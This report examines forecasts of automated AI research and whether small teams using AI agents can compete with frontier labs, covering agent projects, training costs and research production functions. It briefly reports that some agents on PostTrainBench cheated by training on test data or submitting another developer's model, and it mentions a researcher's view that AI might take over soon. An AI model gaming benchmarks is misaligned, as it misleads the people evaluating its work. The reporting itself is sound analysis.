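Company leaders' recent forecasts have nevertheless been fairly accurate. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic, and calculated that events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Clark's forecast looks much further ahead, so this pattern may not apply to it. If it did, the date by which he gives a 60% chance could move from the end of 2028 to as late as 2034.

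### The November revisions and the slower view

METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to bring their dates forward. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks progress could soon be so fast that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that he wants developers to pause.

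Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, though this is not her median forecast. The extrapolation requires each gain in AI's research ability to lead to a further gain before easy ideas or compute run short.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's report in a published explanation of it, but two weeks later he objected to these revisions. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often accept that AI will automate AI research. The report doesn't address their reason for expecting a delay, which is that an AI that excels at AI research would still need data from other fields to excel at everything else, and that data takes time to collect.

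Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but labs also use their chips for other work. If Tadepalli is right, a small team would have even less reason to expect the same acceleration, since part of it came from chips the team does not have.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan set out a broader version of the slower view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also think how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its abilities will.

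Many forecasters with early dates accept that this gap exists. Greenblatt's projects showed it, as did METR's tests of judgement. Forecasters disagree about whether most AI research is checkable. Clark describes research as enlarging and repairing systems, which implies that most of it is. Greenblatt thinks most of a lab's machine learning research is not, but that speeding up the rest could still matter a great deal. The need for organisational change may slow progress less inside a lab than in the wider economy, because the people who build the new tools are also the first to use them.

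### Different events or different beliefs?

The table lists the main forecasts in the order people made them. The Forethought estimate is the only one about speed rather than time.

| Forecaster | Event | Date made | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's five interviewees | Faster AI progress, given 900 times the labour | March 2024 | 2 to 20 times as fast |
| FutureSearch, in Lifland and Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | April 2025 | Median 2033 |
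| METR pilot, experts | Threefold acceleration for two years, before 2029 | August 2025 | 20% |
| METR pilot, superforecasters | Threefold acceleration for two years, before 2029 | August 2025 | 8% |
| Cotra | Near-full automation of AI research | January 2026 | 10% by end of 2026 |
| METR's simpler model | More than 99% automation of AI research | February 2026 | Median late 2032 |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | AI R&D parity | April 2026 | 30% by end of 2028, median early 2031 |
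| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | April 2026 | 26% by end of 2028 |
| Cotra, in Redwood Research's post | AI research parity | By April 2026 | Median early 2030 |
| Clark | Frontier model trains its successor alone | May 2026 | 30% by end of 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | November 2026 | About 2028 |
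| Patel, in Mowshowitz | Superintelligence | November 2026 | By 2030 |

Comparing one person's forecasts for several events isolates the effect of how each event is defined. Greenblatt's probabilities for parity in AI research and for its full automation by the end of 2028 differ by only four percentage points. His median for parity across all of AI production and warfare, including manufacturing and mining, is late 2034, more than three years after his median for research parity. The choice of milestone within AI research therefore matters little, but a forecast of research automation is a poor substitute for one about the physical economy.

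The gap between two medians also exaggerates the expected wait between milestones. Greenblatt's medians for research parity and TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work, are about 3.5 years apart. Yet he estimates that if parity came before 2035, the median wait for TED-AI would be about 1.75 years. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these possible delays add up, pushing back the later median.

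Forecasts of the same event made at about the same time differ because the forecasters hold different beliefs. Lifland and Jurkovic asked three professional forecasters at FutureSearch to use one of the models behind AI 2027. The model estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, then how much longer AI will need before it can handle a lab's real work. Jurkovic's median for a superhuman coder was 2027, Lifland's was 2028 and FutureSearch's was 2032, with an 80% interval from 2026 to after 2050. The five-year gap came entirely from their choice of inputs. When they adjusted for factors the model left out, Jurkovic's median moved to 2028, Lifland's to 2030 and FutureSearch's to 2033.

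By contrast, Cotra's and Greenblatt's medians for research parity were only about a year apart. They read much of the same evidence and discuss it with each other, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two independent forecasters.

Clark's 60% forecast for the end of 2028 is higher than Greenblatt's 26% partly because Clark's event is easier. It would occur if a model trained a slightly better successor by itself, but Greenblatt would not count that as full automation if the lab's human researchers could still do it much faster. Greenblatt has published no probability for Clark's event, so it is unclear exactly how much of the 34-point gap comes from different definitions and how much from different beliefs. Clark is also more confident than Greenblatt that routine engineering can advance research.

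Forecasts made before and after METR's November assessment should also be considered separately. In May, Clark gave the event he had defined only a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In November, the AI Futures Project thought a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, would probably arrive by that date. These outside forecasters now expect faster progress than Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, did six months earlier, though some of the difference would presumably disappear if he updated his numbers.

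### What the forecasts leave out for small teams

None of these forecasts gives a date for a small team or anyone else outside the frontier labs. Clark's comes closest. He expects that the first model to train its successor from start to finish will be a non-frontier model, and in May 2026 he thought this could happen within a year or two, or by mid-2028. He expects frontier models to take longer because they cost far more and many people work extremely hard on them.

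If Clark is right, a small team could soon have the skills to train a modest model without hiring specialists. The team would still be behind the frontier labs, which passed that level earlier. His argument also implies that the expense of frontier training will remain an obstacle even after the training of smaller models is automated.

As of April 2026, agents were still worse than professional researchers at fine-tuning even models that a small team could afford. Clark cites a test in which agents fine-tune open-weight models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions that professional researchers had made. Those researchers include staff at frontier labs, so the standard is high, but a small team would have to meet it.

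Some investors are funding companies outside the frontier labs. Clark mentions two start-ups that aim to automate AI research, Mirendil and Recursive Superintelligence. Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million, which would buy 25,000 H100-equivalents at $20,000 each, about 2% of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The investment suggests that its backers think automated research can be valuable with far less compute than a frontier lab has, but we can't tell from it whether they expect the start-up to match a frontier lab.

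A forecast of when a lab will automate research can still give a rough date for when small teams will stop being short of skilled researchers. The dates for automated research in the table run from 2027 to the early 2030s. If outsiders keep getting access within months, that delay adds much less uncertainty to a small team's date than the forecasters' disagreement does. If labs keep their automated researchers to themselves, the delay could become the larger uncertainty.

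## What have small teams built with AI agents so far?

No small team has publicly shown a frontier-level model built with AI agents. But since early 2026, individuals and small groups have used agents to speed up the training of small models, fine-tune medium-sized ones and improve a search system that handles over a billion requests a day. These projects are more direct evidence about small teams than forecasts for frontier labs are, although each covers only part of what a lab does.

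### How an agent runs its own experiments

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, is one of the simplest examples. A person gives an AI agent a working program that trains a small language model, plus a text file of instructions. As Karpathy (2026) describes it, the agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks whether the result improved. It keeps or discards the change, then tries another, and the person can read the log in the morning.

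Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* lists the restrictions that make autoresearch work. The agent can edit only the training file, not the scoring, so it can't raise its score by making the test easier. Every run lasts five minutes, which keeps the results comparable. The agent also saves each experiment and reads the earlier ones before planning the next. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

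Karpathy's agent found its 11% speed-up with this loop. According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), the agent worked on a small model, and Karpathy then applied its changes to a larger one. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, tried autoresearch on the company's internal data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments overnight.

Some critics said Google, Microsoft and others had automated this kind of search years ago under the name AutoML. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker than his agent, because it can write any code, learn from previous experiments and look things up online.

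Results from *AutoScientists* (2026) partly support the critics. Its teams of agents ran 75 experiments on Karpathy's task, using a single H100 chip, and found seven improvements. More than half the total gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates. Five of the other six improvements mostly amounted to changing a number, such as cutting the network from eight layers to seven. A conventional search could probably have found these too, but someone would first have had to decide which numbers to vary.

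### Why a long training run is harder

The loop suits problems where each attempt takes little time and computing power, a program can score the results, and bad changes are easy to undo. One hundred five-minute experiments take about eight hours. If each experiment took three months, running them one after another would take 25 years, and running them all at once would require a hundred times as many chips.

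Karpathy expects labs to get around this by having agents tune small models and then test the most promising ideas on larger and larger ones. He calls this "just engineering". But a change that improves a small model trained for five minutes may not improve a large one trained for a month. For instance, a smaller batch allows more updates in a short run, which may matter much less in a long one. Larger tests also cost more, so a team can check fewer ideas at each step.

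A team that can't test every idea has to predict which ones will work. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five AI models could predict the effects of 288 proposed changes to machine learning programs. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in the results. In a simple statistical model, choosing the idea Claude ranked highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea available, compared with 42% for GLM-5.3 and 36% for Kimi K3, both open-weight models. A small team that relied on open-weight models would therefore waste more of the few expensive experiments it can run. But the study used fairly small prediction tasks, so these percentages may not apply to large training runs.

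Agents also have to work out why a run failed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, point out that an error may show up only after hours of work, and may come from the data, the model's design, the settings or the computers. In their system, AiScientist, agents keep plans, experiment logs and diagnoses in shared files for later agents to read. Removing these files cut AiScientist's medal rate on a set of machine learning contests by 32 percentage points. Each contest lasted only a day, and a project that lasts months is presumably harder to keep track of.

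### Speed records on small models

Researchers have also entered agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the code behind one record and asked them to reproduce the next. The agents of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

By April 2026, METR had credited agents with four new records. One came from *Aster* (2026), an AI system that cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by rewriting low-level code for the chips. In July, METR estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. At that rate, Aster's improvement would have cost about $4,000.

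*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much bigger effort by the start-up Prime Intellect. For two weeks, two coding agents worked on a version of the contest where the goal is to use fewer training steps. In about 10,000 runs, they cut the number of steps by 2%, from the human baseline of 2,990 to 2,930. This took about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost $35,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. METR's estimate suggests that people would need about $5,000 of labour for a 2% gain, although that estimate is for the main contest and leaves out the compute that people use. The agents made up for a shortage of researchers by using a lot of chip time, which was available because Prime Intellect's chips were otherwise idle.

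By August the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* tested 18 AI models on the same kind of task, this time without internet access so they couldn't copy published solutions. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in under nine days, which closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record. Kimi K3 closed 52%, nearly as much as Claude Opus 5. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs.

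Small-model contests can produce methods that are useful for training larger models. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2 with Muon, a method that humans invented and first showed to work in the speedrun.

### Contests, replications and post-training

MLE-bench tests AI on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. An agent gets the data and a scoring rule, builds a model, and earns a medal if its score would have won one in the original contest. Clark reports that the best medal rate rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026.

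Much recent work uses a 22-task version, MLE-bench Lite. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes an open-weight model trained for such contests. Its developers trained a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen series to write a first program, improve it, debug it, and combine two programs into a better one. A separate search program selects the next step. Training raised the share of tasks with medals from 39% to 61%, and a better search program raised it to 71%. Each task took up to 12 hours on one gaming chip, though training the model would have needed much more hardware.

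*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for another 35-billion-parameter model, which won medals on 73% of the tasks, the same as the far larger Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol won medals on 77%, or one more task out of 22. AiScientist reached 82% without special training of the model behind it, although it had twice as much time per task. A small team can therefore run capable agents for this kind of work without relying on a frontier lab to sell them. But Kaggle supplies the data and the goal, and none of the contests involves training a large language model from scratch.

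Rebuilding a published method is closer to what a small team would need to do. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. AiScientist, using the open-weight model GLM-5, met about 34% of the grading criteria. Machine learning PhDs had earlier reached 41% in 48 hours, though the scores are only roughly comparable because the grading differed. AiScientist's attempts cost about $12 per paper, so a small team could afford many of them.

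Agents were still far behind professional researchers in April 2026 on PostTrainBench, which tests post-training on small models. According to Epoch AI, an agent has ten hours on one H100 chip and gets no starter code or human help. Its score is an average over four small models and seven tests. Agents do better when they can concentrate on one skill. In *PostTrainBench*, an agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, compared with 67% for Google's own version, though Google's version had to be good at many other things. Some agents cheated by training on test data or submitting a model that someone else had post-trained.

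Newer projects give agents more support. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that coding skill isn't enough for post-training, because an agent also has to build suitable data, keep training stable and track its results over many hours. Their system provides tools for each task. *RSI-Master* (2026) applies agents to a 35-billion-parameter model, about nine times as large as the biggest in PostTrainBench. Each project gets eight chips and 12 hours.

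Agents do worse when they have to define success themselves. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported a test of five AI models on 25 research challenges. The agents had 12 hours and H100 chips, and had to develop their own experiments and measures of progress. All five models fell below the target.

### Agents on a live search system at Meta

In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) used agents on a much larger system, which ranks the search suggestions people see before they type. Over 31 days, the agents tried 1,097 changes and kept 325. In a test with real users, the final model increased the number of searches by 0.23%, with a margin of error of 0.15 percentage points. Some of the successful changes were published ideas that Meta's team had never tried.

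Engineers no longer had to write and run each experiment, but they still set the goal. An earlier version of the system had optimised predictions of what people would click. The engineers found that this rewarded the model for easy cases, where people were going straight to a particular page. Better scores also did not reliably help users, so the engineers chose a new measure that gave more weight to what people did after clicking.

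Engineers also stepped in when agents got stuck. In the earlier version, agents failed eight times in a row to improve the optimiser, the part of the training code that adjusts the model, before an engineer told them to work on the model's design instead. The final model also made the page load more slowly, which the agents had no reason to avoid because their goal covered only prediction quality.

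Li and colleagues used about 360,000 chip-hours, or more than 480 chips running continuously for the month. At the same assumed price of $2.50 an hour, that would cost $900,000. Three people wrote the paper, but they relied on a working model, user data and a training platform that many others at Meta had built, none of which a three-person start-up would have.

### One researcher and dozens of agents

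One person can direct far more agents when a computer can check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. Mathematicians had known a proof since the 1990s, so the agents translated a known argument into a form that a program could verify. Such a proof divides into many smaller statements, and the program accepts or rejects the proof of each one. Someone using agents to train models would have no equivalent check, because a change can pass every small test and still fail at full scale.

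*AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models how AI could change the size of research teams. Cheaper research work first makes more projects worthwhile, so teams may grow. They shrink later, once AI does nearly all the work people used to do. For a field where AI could eventually do everything except the leader's judging and directing, the median estimate is that teams start to shrink when AI does 91% of the tasks. Data through 2025 show no detectable effect on team size. If AI labs follow the same pattern, agents could make frontier labs bigger before they make small teams sufficient for frontier work.

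The table compares five of these projects. For academic papers, team size is the number of named authors, which leaves out anyone who built the tools or models they used.

| Project | People | Compute | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's autoresearch | 1 | One chip in the public version | 2 days | 11% faster training of a small model |
| AiScientist, by Chen and colleagues | 10 | One chip per task | Up to 24 hours per task | Medals on 82% of contests |
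| MLExpert, by Du and colleagues | 10 | One chip per task, after training the model | Up to 12 hours per task | Medals on 73% of contests |
| Search suggestions, by Li and colleagues | 3 | 360,000 chip-hours | 31 days | 0.23% more searches |
| Anthropic's Fermat proof | 1 | Dozens of agents | 11 days | Complete computer-checked proof |

### What small expert teams could already do

Fairly small groups were training strong models before agents could work alone for hours. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model credits about 200 people, including data annotators and business staff. The final training run used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips and cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had 385 employees in September 2025, according to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. Moonshot had about 300 people around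 the start of 2026, according to press reports. American frontier labs each employ thousands, though many work on sales, products or policy.

All three Chinese companies are too large to count as small teams under this report's definition, but two American groups qualify. The non-profit Ai2 listed about 40 authors on the paper for its OLMo 2 models. The largest of these models slightly outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on Ai2's tests in March 2025. Arcee AI, a start-up of about 30 people, released a 400-billion-parameter model in January 2026. TechCrunch reported that Arcee had spent six months and $20 million on its models, using 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. Arcee considered its largest model comparable to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which had come out nine months earlier and was never at the frontier.

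Thirty skilled people can therefore train a large model from scratch, and a few hundred can get within months of the frontier. Staff numbers alone don't explain why so few organisations have done this. The people at these companies are unusually skilled, and it is still unclear whether agents let less experienced teams do the same or let expert teams do more.

Experts ran most of the agent projects, so the results are weak evidence of what less experienced teams could do. Karpathy helped found OpenAI and had carefully tuned nanochat before his agent started on it. People who know how to train models built Frontis-MA1 and MLExpert, and both projects started from a model that Alibaba had already trained at great expense. A fair test would be to give the same agents to people without this experience and compare the results.

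### Which stages remain unproven?

With little supervision, agents have repeatedly improved training code for small models, usually by a few per cent. They can also write low-level code for chips, which used to require rare specialists. Frontier labs do both kinds of work in their research, but this is only a small part of what they do.

Small teams have also automated some data work. Frontier labs need many practice tasks with automatic scoring for reinforcement learning. The Frontis-MA1 team produced 5,758 such tasks, mostly by having AI convert old Kaggle contests and datasets, then filter out the bad ones. Du and colleagues used agents to choose contests, analyse the data, write the scoring programs and repair mistakes, and people did a final review. This approach works well where data and correct answers already exist, but it is less useful for long, open-ended projects, which have no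 stock of old contests to convert.

In post-training, agents can teach a small model one skill, sometimes better than its original developer did. Making a model good at many skills is harder, because training that improves one ability can damage another. Human teams spend much of their effort balancing abilities, and PostTrainBench suggests that agents were well behind them at this in early 2026.

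None of these projects shows agents carrying out a large pretraining run, the stage when a model learns from trillions of words of text. Arcee completed such a run with 30 people, but it used about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth or less of what GPT-4 used. At frontier scale, a developer has to keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, decide what to do when training becomes unstable, and commit most of the budget before knowing whether the design works. Agents at frontier labs may already help with these tasks, but the labs publish few details.

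Agents also haven't shown that they can choose a good research direction for a whole model. People picked the goal in nearly every successful case, and at Meta they had to replace a goal that turned out to be misleading. A small team with agents would still need at least a few people who can notice such mistakes.

Some of these gaps could close quickly. Agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun records in 2025 but set new ones in 2026. However, they could make thousands of attempts at the speedrun because each one took little compute, and a large training run takes too much compute to repeat that often.

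## If AI supplies the skill, does compute still keep small teams out?

If agents could do everything a frontier lab's researchers and engineers do, and a small team could use them for free, the team would still have to pay for chips. How much this would hold the team back depends on what share of a lab's spending goes to people and whether extra skill can make up for fewer experiments.

### How much would free labour save?

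Training costs were rising quickly long before agents could help. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 3.1. The estimate counted electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. By this measure, the Go program AlphaGo Zero cost about $600,000 in 2017 and GPT-4 about $40 million in 2022. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

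Buying the hardware costs far more than using it for one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the cost of the run. A small team could rent instead, but estimates of training costs based on cloud rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on the value the hardware lost.

For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), the same study added the cost of experiments, failed runs and research staff. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total, so free labour would cut the total to between 71% and 51% of its original size. The 49% is for Gemini Ultra, and Cottier and colleagues think it is unusually high, partly because Google makes its own chips cheaply. With costs growing 2.4-fold a year, that saving would offset only about five to nine months of growth.

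A small team that could never have recruited such people would gain more than the money saved. But it would still have to pay at least half of a frontier lab's bill.

The staff share has probably fallen since then. According to 2025 data compiled by Epoch AI, staff made up 25% of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and R&D compute in the first nine months of the year, and 28% at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, in the first half. The share at Anthropic was at most 41%, a figure that includes some non-staff costs. These figures cover all employees, including salespeople, so the share for research staff must be lower. They aren't strictly comparable with the older figures, which covered individual models.

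Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Suppose that half of this goes to research and training, roughly OpenAI's split in 2025, and that Anthropic has 5,000 technical staff who each cost $1 million a year (both staff figures are invented). At that quarter's rate, R&D compute would cost about $20 billion a year and staff $5 billion, so free labour would cut the combined $25 billion by only a fifth.

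### Most of the compute goes to experiments

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. Later evidence suggests a higher ratio. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of models it released (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, though both spent far less than OpenAI. The companies spent the rest on experiments, synthetic data and models they never released.

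These are shares of spending, not of arithmetic operations. Experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of operations than of spending, because their runs fail or have to wait for each other, which leaves chips idle more often.

A small team could save most of this money if it already knew what worked. Denain and Wu reasoned that companies behind the frontier should be able to learn from the leaders, skip many experiments and spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit this prediction, but Z.ai does not. Much of MiniMax's final-run spending went on a family of video models, and without them its share could be as low as 12%. The data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they can't show how much experimentation a follower can skip.

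Copying also can't bring a team to parity, so a team with that aim has to run experiments of its own.

### How research output depends on compute and labour

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to produce an output. Let *K* be the compute that a developer uses for experiments, *L* its research labour (human or AI) and *Y* its research output, meaning how quickly its algorithms improve. The simplest version is the Cobb–Douglas function:

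Y = K^a × L^(1 − a).

The exponent *a* sets how strongly output responds to compute. If *a* is 0.5, doubling either compute or labour alone raises output by 41%. Cotra's calculation used 0.5, and Greenblatt's rule uses 0.45.

If *a* is 0.5, a team with the same labour as the leader but a tenth of the compute has 0.1^0.5, or about 0.32, times the leader's research output. To match the leader, it would need ten times as much labour.

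The Cobb–Douglas function implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. This can't be true in extreme cases, since a million researchers sharing one chip would soon have nothing left to do but wait. A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, allows for this:

Y = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r).

The parameter *r* determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), or how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to compute, a cost-conscious lab will use σ% more labour per unit of compute. An elasticity near zero means the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. An elasticity of 1 gives the Cobb–Douglas function, and above 1, researchers can replace chips quite easily.

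The table shows the output of a team with a tenth of the leader's compute. The leader's output is set to 1, and both inputs matter equally at the leader's current mix.

| Elasticity | Equal labour | Ten times the leader's labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43 | 3.0 | No limit |
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.0 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

If the elasticity of substitution between skill and compute is 1 or more, a team with enough skill can overcome a tenfold shortage of compute. If it is 0.5, a team with that shortage can reach only a fifth of the leader's output, even with unlimited skill.

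There is little evidence about the true elasticity. Forethought's five interviewees guessed that 900 times the labour would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, which corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.6 and 1. METR's assessment of Anthropic also suggests a value above 0.5. Its figures imply that AI has made the company's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, which requires algorithms to improve at least twice as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research output unless compute also grew.

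But compute for experiments may have grown too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that faster researchers have more ideas to test, which gives their lab a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli concludes that AI labour caused less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%. Greenblatt's exponents give a similar answer. If labour and experiment compute grow in proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. If experiment compute did grow, METR's findings are weaker evidence that labour can replace compute.

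### AI labour also needs chips

A small team could match a lab's labour only by using AI, and AI runs on chips. If the team has a tenth of the leader's compute and divides it between agents and experiments in the same way, it has a tenth of both inputs, so its output is 0.1 of the leader's rather than 0.32. This holds for any exponent and any elasticity, because both functions assume that multiplying both inputs by the same factor multiplies output by that factor too.

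Automation could therefore leave a small team further behind. The team in the earlier example has a twentieth of the lab's engineers and at first produces about a forty-fifth as much research. Once AI does all the work, having those engineers no longer helps, and the team's shortage of compute limits it to a hundredth of the lab's output.

Renting agents from a lab does not solve a small team's compute problem, because the team pays for both agents and experiments from the same budget.

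Agents are cheap compared with large experiments. An agent that works around the clock for a week costs about $3,700 at $22 an hour, the rate in Anthropic's supervision project. A one-day experiment on the example team's 4,200 research chips would cost about $250,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. The team could afford to have dozens of agents spend a week planning it.

But the leader can afford this too. If the elasticity is below 1, both sides can buy agents until more of them make almost no difference. The gap in output then approaches the tenfold gap in experiment compute. If the elasticity is 1, extra agents keep helping, so the leader has a reason to buy ten times as many as the team. Cheap agents would narrow the gap only if the leader failed to buy agents it could use.

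### Could smaller experiments or better taste help?

Small experiments cost so little that a team could run thousands of them. Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a run as

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour,

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. They assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is the figure for an H100, and a utilisation of 15–35% for most kinds of training. At 25% utilisation and $2.50 an hour, an experiment of 10^20 FLOP costs about $280 and one of 10^25 FLOP costs about $28 million. For the price of one large test, a team could run 100,000 small ones.

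Small tests can miss methods that pay off only at scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the example of mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. In his made-up numbers, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A team that tested it only at the smaller size might mistake the 10% gain for noise.

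A series of tests at increasing sizes would reveal more. If the gain in Davidson's example grew by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, it would be 1.4 times at 10^21 FLOP and 1.8 times at 10^22. Testing at all three sizes would cost about $31,000 and show the team the trend. This works only if the gain grows smoothly, because a method that does nothing useful below 10^24 FLOP would look like a failure in every test the team could easily afford.

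Davidson thinks scale-dependent methods do little to stop AI research from speeding itself up at a leading lab, because labs probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. A small team is limited to smaller runs, so it has less reason for optimism.

A shortage of compute can also encourage useful ideas. Epoch AI points out that labs with little compute have a strong incentive to try risky methods that could save a lot of it, while a failed attempt wastes much more compute in a frontier-sized run. DeepSeek, for example, developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. But Epoch AI adds that a lab still needs a lot of compute to check whether such methods scale.

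Better research taste would let a team learn more from each experiment. At 0.32 of the leader's output, it would have to learn about 3.2 times as much per experiment to catch up. That is less than the fourfold gap that the AI Futures Project guesses exists between the best human researchers and typical ones. A brilliant team with a tenth of the compute might therefore keep up with a lab of typical researchers, if it had as much labour. But leading labs already employ many of the best people, and the brilliant team would lose its advantage once everyone could use AI with better taste than any human.

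### Limits to running research in parallel

The calculations so far assume that a leader with ten times the inputs does ten times as much research, but it may do less. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, observes that a second factory doubles the supply of robots, while a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results.

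Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, proposes that effective research effort depends on the scarcer of two things, the raw inputs and the "parallelization technology" that lets many researchers or agents work at once. Agent teams are one example.

He describes two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is the serial depth of experiments, meaning that some computations have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips make each chain of computations finish sooner. The second is coordination, because a million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

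Both bottlenecks are likely to affect the leader first. Suppose that a lab can run 100 large experiments at once and a small team can run 10, but that only 20 different ideas are worth testing at any time. The lab's advantage falls from tenfold to twofold. (These numbers are invented, and the lab could use its spare chips for larger versions of the same experiments.)

A lower limit on parallel work helps small teams, but automation may raise that limit. AI systems doing research can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in how many can work together, which would mainly help whoever can run the most copies. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so a hundred copies may explore fewer ideas than a hundred people would.

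Trammell thinks a lack of raw inputs has usually held back technology more than limits on parallel work have. Researchers have barely studied where the limit on parallel work lies for AI. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping.

### How large were Claude's training runs?

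Most of the 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. This is evidence against forecasters' common assumption that reaching the frontier takes a gigantic training run. Outside estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. Anthropic added that many of the models used "considerably less" (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) and later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

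The disclosure may not cover Anthropic's best models. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that it refers only to "most" of the models, so Mythos and Fable could have used more compute, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. According to IT之家, Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so another developer might need more compute for the same result.

At 25% utilisation and $2.50 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $280 million. Across the full range of Denain and Wu's assumptions for ordinary training, it costs between $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so a run with a lot of it would cost more. A well-funded start-up such as Recursive Superintelligence, which has $500 million, could still pay for a run of this size.

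The run would be slow as well as expensive for a small team. The example team would need about 13 months to reach 10^26 FLOP with its 12,000 H100-equivalents, even if it used all of them. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be much more practical, taking about four months.

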